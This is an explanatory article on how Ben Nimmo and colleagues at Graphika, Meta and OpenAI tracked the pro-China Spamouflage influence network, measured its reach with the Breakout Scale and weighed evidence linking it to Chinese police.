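# Ben Nimmo's tracking of the Chinese Spamouflage network, from Graphika to OpenAI

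## Ben Nimmo, the Spamouflage network and the scale for measuring its reach

Spamouflage is a network of fake and hijacked social media accounts that has pushed pro-China messages since at least 2017. It runs on YouTube, Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and many smaller sites. The name joins "spam" and "camouflage", because the accounts bury their political posts under unrelated filler. Ben Nimmo and two colleagues at the research firm Graphika first described the network publicly in September 2019. Platforms have been removing it ever since. Butler (2024), in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, put the total Google had disrupted at more than 175,000 instances of activity on YouTube and Blogger. Yet Nimmo told EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks disinformation, that the network was still active.

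Nimmo has studied Spamouflage at three employers, with different evidence at each. At Graphika he worked from public information such as posts, headlines and account creation dates. Meta holds the account data behind the posts. At OpenAI, investigators can read what an operator types into ChatGPT before anything reaches social media. The recurring judgment across all three is that the network persists and real people mostly ignore it. This agreement is stronger evidence than a single report, but the three sources are less independent than they look, because Nimmo had a hand in each and often measured reach with a scale he designed.

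Nimmo worked in journalism and a NATO press office before co-founding the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Graphika made him its first director of investigations in 2019. Facebook, now Meta, hired him in February 2021, according to Zakrzewski, in *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*, a Washington Post profile from October 2024. The byline of Nimmo and Gleicher (2023), *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022*, gives his title there as global threat intelligence lead. He moved to OpenAI in February 2024, and OpenAI (2026) lists him as principal investigator on its Intelligence and Investigations team. Teams or companies produced most of the reports from these years, so only some of the findings can be attributed to Nimmo personally.

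### Terms and names

Facebook's *Threat Report* (2021) defines influence operations as coordinated efforts to "manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". A state broadcaster can do that openly, but Spamouflage is a covert operation, meaning the people behind it hide who they are.

Coordinated inauthentic behavior is a narrower idea. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines it as coordinated manipulation of public debate in which fake accounts are central. Because the rule concerns conduct, a network of invented people can break it even by posting true statements, while a real person who posts a falsehood under their own name does not. Investigators call it a takedown when a platform ties accounts and pages to such an operation and removes them. The operators lose those accounts but can open new ones, which is how Google's total could climb so high.

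Authentic engagement means likes, replies, shares or follows from real people outside the network. According to Google, of the more than 57,000 Spamouflage channels that YouTube disabled in 2023, 80% had no subscribers. Of more than 900,000 suspended videos, 30% had no views and over 65% had fewer than 100. Butler reported that when the content did draw a response, almost all of it came from other accounts in the same network. A count of likes therefore means little until someone checks who they came from, and deciding which users are authentic still takes judgment. Google wrote that the exceptions, a small set of accounts posing as US residents, drew more engagement from "seemingly authentic users".

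Attribution is a judgment, with stated evidence, about who runs an operation. Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute gives an example in a 2022 Carnegie Endowment collection by Jackson, Smith and colleagues. In August 2019 Twitter released data on 940 accounts that it linked to the Chinese state. The accounts listed locations worldwide, but their posts followed the working day in Beijing. Some had connected from unblocked IP addresses in mainland China, where the government blocks Twitter for ordinary users. Others had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment, then switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. Wallis and his colleagues inferred that a proxy for the government had bought the accounts second-hand.

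None of those clues identifies an office or a person, and investigators often can't get any further. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) judged that a group of ChatGPT accounts likely originated in China and that their prompts used the vocabulary of Chinese public security work, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to. Meta did not link Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement until 2023, four years after Graphika's first report.

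The network has several names because several companies track it. Graphika first called it Spamouflage Dragon. Google and its cybersecurity firm Mandiant call it Dragonbridge. Microsoft calls it Taizi Flood, according to an extract from a Microsoft report in China Digital Times, and previously called it Storm-1376. Each company works from the accounts it can observe, so their lists may not match exactly.

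### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo thought engagement statistics were a poor measure of whether an operation had worked. In *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, a University of Michigan online lesson from his Graphika years, he explained the problems with using them as a proxy and suggested asking where a story is spreading and who is picking it up. *The Breakout Scale*, his 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, turned those questions into a ranking with six categories.

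To place an operation on the scale, an investigator asks whether its content has spread beyond the community where it started and whether it has spread beyond its first platform. A community is a self-defined group of like-minded people who get news or other content from a common source, such as a Facebook group, a cluster of Twitter users who follow one another, or the readers of a local newspaper. Platforms include newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities as well as social media sites. The examples below come from Nimmo's chapter for Jackson and colleagues.

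| Category | How far the content has travelled | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repeat a message and retweet only one another |
| Two | Several platforms without reaching a new community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 sites and usually drew no response |
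| Three | Several platforms, with several communities sharing it on each | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream outlets covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, unveiling leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
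| Six | It causes a real-world or policy effect, or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had run |

An operation moves up the scale when a new kind of carrier, such as a newspaper or a celebrity, spreads its content, not through volume alone. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One if its posts reach only people who already agree with it. Nimmo ranks celebrities, including politicians, above newspapers because a politician can set off coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star can reach people who never read the news. Operations can also skip steps, as Secondary Infektion did when Corbyn's press conference took it from Category Two to Category Five.

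The definition of the top category, Category Six, changed slightly between versions. In 2020 an operation could qualify by triggering a policy response or other concrete action, or by including a call for violence. By 2022 Nimmo required either an actual effect or a credible risk of one, with specific signs of intent and ability, and he excluded generic threats.

In a hypothetical case, thirty fake accounts on X post that a coastal town's new desalination plant is poisoning the harbor. They repost one another, but nobody else joins in, so the operation is in Category One. The operators then upload a video of the claim to YouTube and to a Facebook page with no followers. The operation moves to Category Two because it now spans three platforms, though it still has no outside audience.

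A few days later, an anglers' group and a parents' group on Facebook share the video, and on X, environmental campaigners and some people who follow local politics closely share it too. The investigator confirms that these accounts have ordinary histories from before the campaign and no ties to the original thirty, and raises the rating to Category Three. Then a regional newspaper runs a story on residents' anger and embeds two of the fake accounts' posts. This is Category Four, even if the article also quotes the water company's denial, because the claim has reached new readers and the paper has mistaken the fake accounts for real residents. An article exposing the accounts as fakes would not have counted. None of these ratings measures whether readers changed their minds about the plant.

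Nimmo meant the categories to guide decisions as well as describe operations. He suggests that investigators keep watching a Category One or Two operation until they are confident about attribution. With a Category Three operation, he would often tell the platforms first and delay telling the public, since publicity could push it into Category Four. A careless report on an obscure network can give it the audience it failed to find. Operations in Categories Five and Six should usually be exposed immediately.

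Nimmo placed Spamouflage on the scale in 2022, rating separate moments in the long-running operation. The summary of the 2020 paper does not assign it a category. One Spamouflage video, from November 18, 2020, had a headline about the American epidemic with most of the spaces missing. It appeared on YouTube, on a Facebook page with no followers, and on Twitter, where a cluster of accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures retweeted one another. Nimmo rated that moment Category Two. Venezuela's foreign minister, who had 1.7 million followers, retweeted another video, about the pandemic in the United States, and Nimmo rated that one Category Five.

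Overall, Nimmo judged that Spamouflage consistently stayed at Category Two with occasional breakthroughs to Five, though the same chapter also puts it at Category Three in late 2020, when influencers in several countries began sharing its content. The label "Category Two" on its own leaves out those peaks. The peaks also call for caution, because the Category Five rating rests on one politician's retweet, and a follower count does not measure how many people watched the video.

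### Operations that do not need an audience

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, accepts that the scale works for operations that need to go viral but objects to its use for those that never needed wide exposure. One of its cases is a for-hire service that Anthropic reported in April 2025, whose operators used the company's Claude model to run fake personas promoting clients' political narratives. Anthropic said such operations called for additional frameworks "centered around relationship building and community integration". A persona could spend a year becoming a trusted member of one online group and never leave Category One. The paper proposes a framework that also accounts for community integration, individual conversations between people and AI systems, and information inherent to the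 models.

Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that OpenAI placed a Russia-linked operation built around a sham research institute at the low end of Category Three. She thought its reach was modest but its infrastructure was notable: it had research papers, a "sovereignty index" and a list of experts who had never agreed to appear. Here too, the category reflects reach but not infrastructure.

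*5 year spam*, a report from Clemson University, describes Spamouflage as a tool for suppressing narratives and voices by spamming online discussion. If the aim is to fill a search page with junk so that a critic's posts are hard to find, nobody has to like, share or even read the junk. Harassment can also work when only its target sees it. Nimmo's guiding principle in 2022 was that exposure does not guarantee success, but "not being seen by an audience is an indicator of failure". This is true of persuasion but not of flooding. Nimmo's scale doesn't record what an investigator would need to judge a flooding campaign, such as how much of a search page the spam took up, for how long, and whether the target went quiet.

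Nimmo developed the Breakout Scale in 2020 from the position of outside researchers, who have to assess an operation "without reliable information on what the operation is trying to achieve". He used evidence that anyone could observe and check from the moment of posting, so that operations could be classified in real time. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) described the scale as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the behavior of the people targeted. Nimmo had not presented it as a complete measure, and by 2022 he was writing of "potential impact" and saying that measuring the actual effect on a society would take later analysis of much larger data sets.

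This is a good defense of the scale as a tool for triage, because an investigator who has just found a network cannot wait to learn its operators' goals. It is weaker when people treat a low rating as the verdict on what an operation achieved, and the terminology encourages them to do so. The 2020 paper's subtitle includes "measuring the impact", and OpenAI printed its June 2026 Category One rating under the heading "Impact". EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators*, which compares the scale with other methods, notes that researchers also use "effect" and "effectiveness" when they deal with impact.

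SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) defines influence much more strictly, as a change in behavior from what would probably have happened without the operation. Under this definition, platform metrics and the spread of narratives are only intermediate variables, so a Category Five moment does not prove influence. An operation rated Category Two could still have had some influence, though mass persuasion is unlikely.

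It also matters who does the rating. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson, told Zakrzewski that Nimmo "works for a corporation" and has "certain incentives to downplay the impact". The scale offers some protection, because outsiders can check whether a newspaper or a politician repeated a claim. The low categories are harder to check. Once a platform has deleted the accounts, the public can no longer see who replied to them, and the company's description of how little response they got may be the only one available.

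## Graphika's four reports, 2019 to 2021

Graphika published four reports on Spamouflage while Nimmo worked there, in September 2019, April 2020, August 2020 and February 2021. In the first three, he and his co-authors found almost nobody outside the network responding to it. By the fourth, some real people were responding, including a few with very large followings. All four were open-source investigations, so the researchers could see what an account posted and who replied, but not who was logging in.

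### Following one video across three platforms

Graphika started from data that Twitter released in August 2019 on accounts it linked to the Chinese state. In *Information operations directed at Hong Kong* (2019), Twitter said the accounts targeted the city's protest movement, which opposed a bill that would have allowed extradition to the mainland. The data included more than 3.5 million tweets, and Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019), in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, began by looking at what those tweets linked to.

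Several accounts kept linking to a YouTube channel called Rumor Shredder. It mostly attacked Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire in New York who had fallen out with the Communist Party's leadership and often criticized the party. The original channel had disappeared by mid-2019, but a channel with the same name had started posting that April. Its first video was identical to one the old channel had posted by October 2018, so Nimmo and colleagues concluded that the new channel was a replacement.

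They then searched for that video's Chinese headline. In Twitter's data, five accounts had shared the headline or the link seven times within four days. On YouTube, seven channels had posted the video in late October 2018. Four posted only two seconds of it, probably because somebody had automated the copying badly. The other three posted it in full, among clips of cats, dancing girls and sports. Searches for other Rumor Shredder headlines turned up more channels like these.

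The researchers returned to Twitter to search for the YouTube videos' web addresses and found clusters of accounts sharing them. Accounts in one cluster had bios that read "I love you" and posted about food and travel before attacking Guo and the protesters. The researchers linked another cluster to the network through its messages and its use of spam. An account called Microview Review, created in August 2019, was at the center of this cluster. Most of its 262 followers were accounts created that summer, and some used the same stock photograph.

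Two Facebook pages, both made to look like personal profiles, had shared the original Rumor Shredder video. One of them, Zhoubian, had a single follower but reposted material from many other accounts. Nimmo and his colleagues examined those accounts and found more than 120 accounts and pages. Some of the accounts had the names of young Bangladeshi men and had switched to Chinese earlier that year. A friend of one of the men asked him, in Bengali, what he had said. The researchers concluded that real people had created these accounts and then lost or sold them.

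Anybody can repost a video, so a shared headline does not show that two accounts have the same operator. The 2019 report conceded that the YouTube channels might have belonged to Rumor Shredder's operators or to unaffiliated supporters. Behavior was better evidence. For example, two Facebook accounts with different names published identical posts in the same order. In *Spamouflage Breakout* (2021), Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng explained that they used content to find possible members of the network and behavior to identify the ones they were confident about. They did not consider any single indicator enough.

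### Spam as cover

The accounts began attacking Guo in 2018. In 2019 they also began criticizing the Hong Kong protesters and praising the city's police. Alongside these political posts, they published TikTok clips, landscapes, recipes and sayings about life. Nimmo and colleagues thought this filler was meant to dilute the political content, perhaps to get past YouTube's detection systems, and named the network after it.

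Another explanation, which Graphika raised the following year, is that some of the accounts may have been commercial spammers hired temporarily, in which case the filler was their usual content. Both explanations could be true. Of the three channels that had posted the Rumor Shredder video in full, two stopped posting in April 2019 and the third was posting cat videos in September.

Buying or hijacking old accounts also gave the network impressive statistics that its own posts had not earned. A YouTube channel called "Michael Welsh", created in September 2012, had more than 796,000 lifetime views. Almost all of them came from episodes of *The Good Life*, a 1970s British sitcom, which averaged about 20,000 views each. The channel posted its last episode in September 2016 and nothing more until June 9, 2019, when it posted a video urging the people of Hong Kong to support the extradition bill.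 That video got 45 views, and Nimmo and colleagues put the average for later posts at around 30.

At that rate, a hundred new videos would have added about 3,000 views, less than half of one percent of the channel's total. The dates of the individual videos showed that the audience had come for other content and had not stayed, so lifetime views made the operation's audience look larger than it was.

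On Facebook, too, the accounts and pages liked and shared one another's posts, and almost nobody else reacted. The researchers called the network's likely reach among real users "marginal at best", but said open-source research could not measure how this activity affected the platforms' recommendation systems.

### The 2019 view on state backing

Nimmo and colleagues judged in 2019 that Spamouflage was probably not a state-backed operation. They thought unknown individuals ran it, and that it was smaller and less professional than the operation Twitter and Facebook had just exposed.

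The operation looked hasty because many accounts began posting around June 2019, after the protests had started, and the operators had not deleted the old posts that gave the accounts away. It also looked cheap because it relied on the sort of spam accounts that anyone could buy on the black market. The operators made little effort to find an audience. They did not appear to tag real users, organize events or run advertisements, as more sophisticated operations do.

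Even then, the use of cheap accounts was weak evidence against state backing, because the accounts that Twitter had tied to the Chinese state were apparently second-hand too. DFRLab's *Twitter’s Hong Kong Archives*, an analysis by the Atlantic Council lab that Nimmo had co-founded, suggested that those accounts may have come from a "retweet farm", a commercial service that shares posts in bulk.

Haste and poor outreach are better evidence of the operators' skill than of who was paying them, since a government can hire a clumsy contractor. Twitter could also see the internet addresses its accounts had connected from, while Graphika had no comparable data for Spamouflage. By August 2020 Graphika was making the narrower claim that it had not yet been able to establish a connection between the network and government entities.

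### The two returns in 2020

Takedowns by the three platforms in August and September 2019 drove the network into hiding. Nimmo, François and colleagues reported in *Return of the (Spamouflage) Dragon* (April 2020) that it had returned early that year. The operators had created some new accounts and revived dormant ones. They still posted about Hong Kong and critics of the Chinese government, but now also praised China's response to COVID-19 while other countries were accusing it of covering up the outbreak.

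In June 2020 the network began publishing videos in English aimed at the United States. Nimmo, François and colleagues, in *Spamouflage Goes to America*, dated the earliest to June 13 and had found more than two dozen by the start of August. The videos attacked the American response to the pandemic, police violence and the Trump administration's moves against TikTok. The network made the videos quickly and badly. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced new limits on Chinese technology companies on August 5, and a video attacking the policy appeared just under 36 hours later. The videos used an automated voice that read "U.S." as "us".

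Some of the accounts now had AI-generated profile pictures. Image generators of that period put the eyes in the same place in every face, so Nimmo and colleagues overlaid the pictures and found that the eyes lined up.

The videos still lacked real viewers. A YouTube video from July 24 had ten views and 53 likes. The same video on Facebook had five views and 101 likes when the researchers first checked, but 60 of those likes were gone two days later, probably because Facebook had removed the accounts behind them. One upload of another video had more than 14,000 views, but it had no comments and was on a repurposed channel, and the researchers advised skepticism about the number.

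Graphika's work also contributed to takedowns. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Google had removed more than 2,500 China-linked YouTube channels in the second quarter of 2020 and had acknowledged receiving leads from Graphika.

### The breakout of 2021

Graphika released *Spamouflage Breakout* on February 4, 2021. Nimmo and colleagues counted more than 1,400 unique videos from the network between February 9, 2020, and January 26, 2021. They counted by headline because the accounts disappeared too quickly to track. They expected the total to be too low, especially for early 2020. In the second half of 2020, the network typically released three to five new videos a day with English voice-overs and about as many in Chinese. One video included footage of the January 6 attack on the US Capitol from 17 hours earlier.

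Graphika used "breakout" to mean that real users outside the network had begun to engage with its content, which is also the first thing Nimmo's Breakout Scale measures. It attributed the change mainly to persona accounts, which are fake accounts with enough personality and history to pass for real individuals. It identified a dozen on Twitter, compared with hundreds of simple fakes. Some of the dozen, like the simple fakes, had no discernible effect.

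The most important account was called He Jingrun. It dated from 2009, but its first recorded tweet was from January 7, 2020. Its profile picture, of a young woman, had been circulating on Chinese websites since at least 2017. The account commented on the news, defended Chinese policy and replied to Donald Trump and Taylor Swift. Between these posts it shared Spamouflage videos, often with the opening titles cut off. Nimmo and his colleagues established the account's link to the network by finding the same videos, with titles, on other Spamouflage accounts. They thought the operators had cut the titles to hide that link. Cutting them would also have made the account harder to find with the headline searches that had worked in 2019.

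Chinese diplomats often shared its posts. The ambassador to Iran retweeted the account 25 times, and the embassy in France did so 18 times. Khurram Nawaz Gandapur, a Pakistani politician with 91,000 followers, retweeted it 37 times, and the Chilean politician Hugo Gutierrez did so four times. Mike Bai, a senior executive at the technology company Huawei in Europe, retweeted it 55 times in four months. Huawei Europe, which had more than five million followers, retweeted a Spamouflage video about China's development that the account had posted.

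A post could reach more people once a diplomat had shared it. On March 22, 2020, the He Jingrun account tweeted a video of a parade for medical workers. The next day China's ambassador to Panama shared the tweet and added the name of the city. About ten hours later TVN Noticias, a Panamanian news channel with 866,000 followers, posted the video with almost the same text as the ambassador's and tagged both accounts.

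The parade video had also appeared on a Chinese state outlet, and Nimmo and colleagues did not identify it as a Spamouflage production. Some of the account's other successes had even less to do with propaganda. For example, an Indian outlet embedded the account's tweet about lightning strikes in the United States. These cases show that outsiders took He Jingrun for a real person, but the Huawei Europe retweet is better evidence that the network's own videos were spreading beyond it.

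Graphika placed the breakout in the second half of 2020 and wrote that before then it had seen only members of the network responding. Yet its own evidence shows the Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian retweeting the persona He Jingrun on February 21, 2020, and the Panamanian broadcast account following in March. Graphika had probably not yet connected the persona to Spamouflage when it reported in August that the network had no real engagement. Such a finding covers only the accounts that investigators have identified, and the most convincing ones are the hardest to identify.

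A second persona, Li Ruoshui, used a Chinese actress's photograph and went through seven Twitter accounts, each replacing the last after it was suspended. The third posted mainly in Spanish and had more than 2,000 followers by late November 2020, most of them interested in Venezuela and the Latin American left. Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted this account, and George Galloway, a former British member of parliament, shared its posts three times. The fourth account's operators appear to have bought followers before looking for real ones.

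### YouTube, Facebook and the limits of the success

Spamouflage broke out on YouTube through four channels that used the names of real pro-Beijing commentators and mixed the commentators' talks or news clips with Spamouflage videos. The channel named for the Hong Kong politician Victor Chan had more than 28,000 subscribers, and its ten latest videos averaged 2,800 views. That is very few for YouTube, but roughly ninety times what the political videos on "Michael Welsh" had drawn.

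Nimmo and colleagues could not tell whether the network ran these channels or only had their cooperation. A channel in the name of a Taiwanese commentator, Li Jian-nan, listed a contact address that began with the name of the retired Chinese admiral supposedly behind another of the four. Two of the channels opened Spamouflage videos with a one-second notice saying that the clips came from online sources. The channels' view counts do not show whether the network had built or acquired this audience itself or had reached a new audience through independent channels.

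The network had no breakout on Facebook, where its pages kept sharing and praising one another's posts. Many pages had between 3,500 and 4,500 followers, yet individual posts drew almost no response. Facebook displayed the country a page was run from once it passed 5,000 followers, and Graphika suspected that somebody had supplied fake followers and stopped just short of that threshold.

Graphika called the network's success "sporadic". Of its many thousands of accounts, a handful had reached real users, producing a few tweets shared by influential people and a few dozen videos with significant audiences. These gains were also easy to lose. Twitter suspended the He Jingrun account in early January 2021, and although two Chinese diplomats welcomed its replacement, only 35 users had mentioned the new account by January 26. Nimmo was blunter in an interview for Frontline's *Chinese Spam Network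 Aims to Discredit U.S. COVID Vaccine and Response* (2021): "fundamentally they're still not very good at what they do."

### The diplomats and the unanswered question of who ran it

Chinese officials were the network's most dependable outside amplifiers. Nimmo and colleagues estimated that officials liked or retweeted Spamouflage videos on Twitter at least 400 times a month from September to November 2020. In their sample from one week in November, eight official accounts produced 57 likes and 38 retweets, mostly from diplomats posted to Pakistan. Likes do much less than retweets to put a video in front of new people, so the monthly figure overstates how far officials spread the videos.

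The authors found no evidence that the diplomats knew the accounts were fake. The Diplomat's *Beijing Is Getting Better at Disinformation on Global Social Media* (2021) said the diplomats may have mistaken them for genuine "patriotic" internet users. Officials abroad routinely shared friendly content, and a convincing persona would have fitted in easily. Still, a Chinese diplomat who retweets praise of China is weaker evidence of a new audience than a Panamanian broadcaster or a Pakistani politician.

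Graphika suggested that the personas were also useful to officials. In August 2020 Twitter began labeling government accounts and state media, but a persona posing as a young woman could post the same message without a label. The labels may explain why the personas became more useful that autumn, but not why the operators created them, since He Jingrun and the first Li Ruoshui account already existed by January 2020, seven months before the labeling began.

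In its 2019 report, Graphika inferred from the poor quality of the accounts that no state was involved. In 2021 Nimmo told Frontline that Graphika still could not determine who was behind them, but that the bulk purchases and daily output suggested an organized, funded effort. He found it hard to believe that "a bunch of amateurs" could work on that scale. The Diplomat reported that separate researchers had concluded from the volume, speed and sophistication of the activity that some Chinese state backing was very likely.

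Even so, the network's practice of buying accounts made its operator harder to identify. Hundreds of its Twitter accounts had bios copied from lines of Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, including words broken at the ends of lines. Nimmo and colleagues traced the fragments to one online edition of the novel, then found other accounts with the same fragments advertising Turkish chat services and posting pornography. A vendor had probably made all the accounts and sold them to several customers. The researchers could therefore learn about the vendor from the accounts' names, photographs and creation dates, but only the platforms held the records that could identify the customer.

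## Meta's 2023 takedown and the link to Chinese police

On August 29, 2023, Meta announced that it had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts belonging to Spamouflage. In Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* for the second quarter, Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023) found the network on more than 50 platforms and forums and judged it to be the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation. They also linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, although in 2019 Nimmo and his co-authors had judged that it was probably not state-backed.

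The investigation began with public reports that fake accounts were targeting a human-rights group in late 2022. Meta did not name the group when it described this lead. It was probably Safeguard Defenders, which had accused China that September of running unofficial police stations abroad. Spamouflage accounts were attacking Safeguard Defenders.

### How Meta joined the clusters

Meta had been removing batches of spammy accounts since August 2019. Nimmo said in Michigan Public's *Meta says Chinese, Russian influence operations are among the biggest it's taken down* (2023) that researchers suspected the batches were connected but had not been able to prove it.

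Some of the new evidence came from data that Graphika never had. Meta found separate clusters of accounts run from many parts of China. The operators in each cluster kept office hours, with posting that picked up in mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, stopped for lunch and supper, and resumed in the evening. Some clusters were hundreds of miles apart but repeatedly used the same proxy servers, many of them in the United States. A proxy server relays a user's traffic so that websites receive the server's address instead of the user's. Meta inferred that somebody was centrally supplying the operators with internet access.

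Neither clue would be enough alone, because more than a billion people live on Beijing time and unrelated customers can rent the same proxy. The wording of the posts was stronger evidence. Hundreds of accounts on X, Reddit, Tumblr, a Canadian forum and other sites posted the same short comments, written in the first person as if each described the writer's own life. Operators sometimes pasted in a serial number with the comment, apparently from a numbered list, as in one Pinterest post that began with the number 20.

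The headlines, including "Rummors and truth of COVID-19" and "Guo Wengui's Lies, Little Ant's Drugs", were just as distinctive. Two people are unlikely to write either of those independently. Meta published a selection of headlines so that outside researchers could run the kind of search Graphika had used in 2019.

"It really is all one operation," Nimmo told Michigan Public. The evidence supports this insofar as the operators shared instructions and infrastructure, but it does not show that they all had the same employer. Meta also had no account records from other companies' sites, so Nimmo and colleagues described many of the accounts there as "likely" Spamouflage. The figure of 50 platforms therefore depends partly on matching public posts, as Graphika had done.

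### Smaller sites and a planted research paper

In 2019 the network concentrated on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. As those companies got better at catching it, the operators began posting articles on smaller sites and sharing the links on the large ones. Meta found likely activity on Nairaland, a Nigerian forum, on the Indonesian forum Kaskus and on a local site for Chinese speakers in Melbourne. Posts attacking Li-Meng Yan, a Chinese virologist who said that COVID-19 came from a Chinese laboratory, appeared on TripAdvisor. When Facebook removes a link to an article on one of these sites, the article stays online.

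The most elaborate example was a campaign to blame the United States for COVID-19. The operators apparently began by writing a 66-page "research paper" and uploading it to Zenodo, an open repository for academic work. The paper consistently misspelled the names of its main characters. They then posted two videos on YouTube and Vimeo to promote it. Next, they placed an article on LiveJournal, Tumblr, Medium and other sites. The article cited the paper, embedded the videos and accused the United States of hiding where the virus came from. Finally, the operators used accounts on Facebook, X, Reddit and elsewhere to spread the links.

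A reader who followed one of those links would have found an article with a citation and two supporting videos, all made by the same operators, and might have taken them for three separate sources.

Nimmo and colleagues compared this with Secondary Infektion, the Russian operation that planted forged documents online. The Russian operators typically used an account for one post and then abandoned it, sometimes within minutes, while a Spamouflage account would typically post the same article five to ten times over a few days. This repetition made the accounts easier to find, but it also meant a single article could appear hundreds of times, and many companies would have to act to remove it. Meta was not sure the operators had planned it that way, since they may only have been filling a production quota.

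Meta found little sign that new communities were picking up the network's content, so the spread to 50 platforms would not have taken the operation past Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

### Why 560,000 followers were not an audience

About 560,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Facebook Pages, but only about 870 followed its Instagram accounts and fewer than ten had joined its Facebook Groups.

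Meta said the operators had bought the Pages from commercial spammers, who had already filled them with fake followers. Those followers came mainly from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. The Pages posted mostly in Chinese and English, and the operation targeted Taiwan, the United States, Australia, Britain, Japan and Chinese speakers around the world. If the posts had attracted the followers, many of those followers should have been in the targeted places.

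This is good evidence that the follower count was misleading, but it does not show how many real people saw the posts. Meta wrote that it found no evidence of substantial engagement from authentic communities, but it gave no count of likes or shares from real users that outsiders could check.

The new owners often didn't bother to redecorate. One Page had been advertising lingerie in Chinese when it abruptly switched to English and began posting about riots in Kazakhstan. The content was no more careful:

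- A Medium account published an attack on the *New Yorker* journalist Jiayang Fan in Chinese and English, with each headline on the wrong version.
- Posts about George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, called him "Freud".
- A cartoon attacking Safeguard Defenders called the group the "Protection guard", apparently because nobody had checked an automatic translation.
- On September 17, 2022, an account was still looking forward to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which had taken place in August.

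Nimmo called Spamouflage the "largest, though unsuccessful, and most prolific covert influence operation" known at the time, according to DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China* (2023). He told Michigan Public that real people who came across its messages quite often replied that the account was fake. Meta acknowledged in its report that influencers had occasionally amplified the network on Twitter and YouTube, as in the 2021 breakout, but judged its overall reach very low. The company still expected the operators to keep trying, according to Morris's *Meta says it disrupted a massive disinformation campaign from China* (2023).

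Nimmo wondered whom the posts were for, given how little the effort had achieved. He said the operators might have wanted an audience abroad, or they might have been "just trying to show the people who are paying them" how much they were posting. If the second is right, the operators would not have seen low engagement as a failure.

### What Meta published about the police link

Meta reported that the people behind the network had tried to hide, but that its investigation had found "links to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". Rosen (2023), Meta's chief information security officer, used almost the same words when he announced the takedown in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*.

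The company did not name the individuals or their agency. It did not say whether "associated with" meant serving officers, contractors or others, or how many of the clusters it could connect to them. Michigan Public reported that Meta gave no further details of how it had made the link, beyond saying that it uses technical signals and behavior, such as posting times and language, in its attributions.

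Some news coverage went further than Meta, which had reported only a link to individuals. Morris wrote that Chinese law enforcement had organized the campaign, and Michigan Public reported that Meta said Chinese law enforcement was behind it. A link to individuals would fit a police unit running the accounts on orders from above, but also a private company with police officers among its clients.

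Investigators have good reason to withhold technical evidence, because operators who learn what exposed them can avoid it next time. But without that evidence, outsiders can't verify the link to Chinese police, though they can check whether two accounts used the same misspelled headline.

### The Justice Department's complaint

Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn had been more specific in April 2023, four months before Meta's report, when they charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, with harassing U.S.-based critics of the Chinese government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* describes the main allegations.

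According to prosecutors, the officers belonged to a task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group and worked from a ministry facility in Beijing. They allegedly created thousands of fake personas on Twitter and other sites. Ministry headquarters chose the topics, which included Hong Kong, Xinjiang, COVID-19, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the unrest after Floyd's murder. Prosecutors also described a standing order to harass one well-known critic, and members of the group allegedly used fake accounts to send that critic death threats.

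The department said investigators had obtained a guide for new members on setting up and running fake accounts, and official instructions to write articles and make videos on particular themes. If these documents are what prosecutors say they are, they are much better evidence of who gave the orders than anything Meta published.

The complaint does not mention Spamouflage. A Meta spokesperson and private researchers told CNN that the social media activity in the complaint was part of the network. In *China is using the world's largest known online disinformation operation to harass Americans*, O'Sullivan, Devine and Gordon also reported that an FBI agent stated in an affidavit that the operation involved "hundreds" of ministry officers across China. Their dispersal and the central choice of topics would both fit the scattered clusters Meta found. Because Meta helped connect the complaint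 to Spamouflage, the complaint is not a fully independent confirmation of Meta's attribution.

No court has tested these claims against the 34 officers, and the law presumes them innocent. The department believed all of them lived in China and described them as at large, so a trial was unlikely. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told CNN that the accusation had "no factual evidence or legal basis". Even convictions would not prove that the police ran every account technology companies have labeled Spamouflage. OpenAI's 2026 evidence on police campaigns, which came from ChatGPT accounts, is also relevant to the extent of police involvement.

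The complaint also complicates the idea that the operators were working to a quota. Prosecutors allege that the group tracked its officers' performance, which suggests that the officers had superiors to impress. But it allegedly rewarded those who ran several personas without being caught, which would have given officers a strong reason to delete a stray serial number before posting.

### Drowning out critics

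Prosecutors alleged that the officers also aimed to "counter and overwhelm" what Chinese activists were saying by using fake personas to spread official messages. Meta's engagement findings do not address this aim.

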